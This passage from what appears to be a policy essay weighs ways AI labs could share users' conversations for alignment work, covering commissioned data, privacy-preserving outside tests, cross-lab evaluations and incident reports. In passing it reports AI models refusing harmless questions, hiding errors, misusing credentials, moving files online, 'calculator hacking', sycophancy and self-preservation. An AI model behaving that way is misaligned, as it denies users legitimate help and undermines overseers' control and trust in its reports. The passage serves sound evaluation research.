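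A simpler option is to find the topics where a model fails and pay people to write new examples. In a 2024 interview quoted by Willison in *Clio*, Anthropic staff described looking for groups of conversations in which Claude refused too often. They were "hiring people to generate data in those domains" and having models generate more, instead of training on those chats. Anthropic now also trains on many users' chats.

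Another developer could do the same with a published list of topics and failure rates. If it learned that chatbots often refuse harmless questions about network security, it could commission 1,000 such questions with good answers, and no user's chat would leave the lab. The writers would miss some of the odd ways real people ask questions. Hiring them would also cost money, which would matter most to small developers, but the questions and answers could be published for everyone to use.

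### Running outsiders' tests on a lab's conversations

A lab could run outsiders' tests on its conversations without releasing them. A developer might submit its model, have it answer 100,000 real prompts on the lab's servers, and get back only the number of replies that contained each kind of failure. An auditor might instead submit a grader, a model that checks the lab's existing replies for a particular problem. OpenAI already tests its own new models on past conversations, so it would mostly need to accept other people's models and graders.

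Outsiders have studied private user data in this way before. The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software that lets people run approved calculations on data they can't see. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, four outside researchers used PySyft to query data at LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion, including a log of how Dailymotion's users responded to recommendations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that the Dailymotion project didn't need an extensive legal review, because the researchers never saw the data. Anthropic's pilot was slow partly because people had to review written descriptions, which are harder to check than numbers.

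Using a rival's model is harder. To test Claude on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI would ordinarily have to send them to Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic sent its model to OpenAI instead, it would risk the model being copied. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way round a similar problem. Google placed a Gemini model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the operator can't read, and outside evaluators sent in confidential test questions. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the model hidden from the evaluators.

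OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small one. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in 2024, used only public material. Nobody appears to have run a rival's model on a lab's private conversations this way, but the setup would be similar, with users' prompts in place of the secret questions.

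Scores can still leak information. A colleague of the Irish bus driver with sarcoidosis could submit a grader that counts chats mentioning both the disease and the town of Kenmare. A count of one would suggest the driver had talked to the chatbot about her illness. The lab could refuse to report small counts, check graders before running them and add random noise. With an ε of 0.1, the noise usually added to counts would change each count by about ten on average. That would hide the driver and make almost no difference to a count of 5,000. But privacy losses add up, and 100 such counts from the same chats would have a combined ε of up to 10, which is almost no guarantee. The lab would have to limit how many questions people ask or keep supplying new conversations.

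This method works well for testing but is of little use for training. A developer could submit ten versions of its model and keep the one with the fewest failures, but it couldn't see which replies went wrong. If a model made up facts in 300 of 100,000 answers, the developer would have to find examples itself before fixing the problem. The same restriction would prevent a rival from copying the lab's replies.

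OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's publicly available models and shared the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic checked OpenAI's models for problems including sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Rivals will therefore sometimes cooperate on alignment without a law. But each company chose its own tests, and a small developer has no comparable way to persuade OpenAI to examine its model. A law could require the largest labs to test smaller developers' models on request, perhaps for a fee.

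### Reporting single failures

Some failures are worth sharing individually. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for doing this and published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, this behaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. All six cases came from training and evaluation and involved unreleased models, so OpenAI didn't need to publish any customer's conversation.

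Reports like these can alert other developers to a kind of failure they hadn't thought to test for. They don't show how common such failures are, and OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* lets the company decide what to disclose. An outside auditor with access to the full list of incidents could check whether OpenAI had left out the worst ones.

A lab could extend this to real users by asking permission when it finds a failure in someone's chat. At the rate of calculator hacking that OpenAI measured, a billion replies would contain about 352,000 cases. Even if only 1% of the users involved agreed to share the exchange, other developers would get more than 3,500 examples of that failure alone. They could use these to write tests and generate more training examples, as *WildTeaming at Scale* did with harmful requests.

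Someone at the lab could read each of these exchanges before publishing it, which would be impossible with millions of chats. But too much redaction would stop other developers from reproducing the failure, especially if it involved a coding agent working on private files. In those cases the lab could recreate the failure with invented files and check that the model still makes the same mistake.

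### How the alternatives compare with open release

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the lab takes the precautions described above.

| Method | Usefulness for alignment | Privacy exposure | Benefit to rivals | Who controls the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | High for training and testing, after heavy filtering | High and permanent | High, especially if replies are included | Anyone who downloads the data |
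| Summaries | Low to moderate: mainly understanding, and weak on rare failures | Very low | Low: they show what customers want | Researchers the lab approves |
| Donated chats | Moderate to high for training and testing, but the sample is biased | Moderate: donors agree, but people they mention don't | Moderate | Anyone who downloads the data, though donors choose what is in it |
| Artificial data | Moderate for training and testing on common requests, poor for rare failures | Low to moderate, depending on ε | Moderate | The lab designs the data, and recipients choose how to use it |
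| New examples on topics where models fail | Moderate for training and testing | Very low | Low to moderate | Whoever commissions the examples |
| Outsiders' tests on a lab's conversations | High for testing, low for training | Low, if the lab limits the number of questions | Low | The outside tester, with the lab's approval |
| Labs' tests of each other's models | Moderate for testing | None, unless they use real chats | Low | The lab that runs the test |
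| Reports of single failures | Moderate: new tests and some training examples, but no failure rates | Low, with consent and careful editing | Low | The lab, unless an auditor helps choose |
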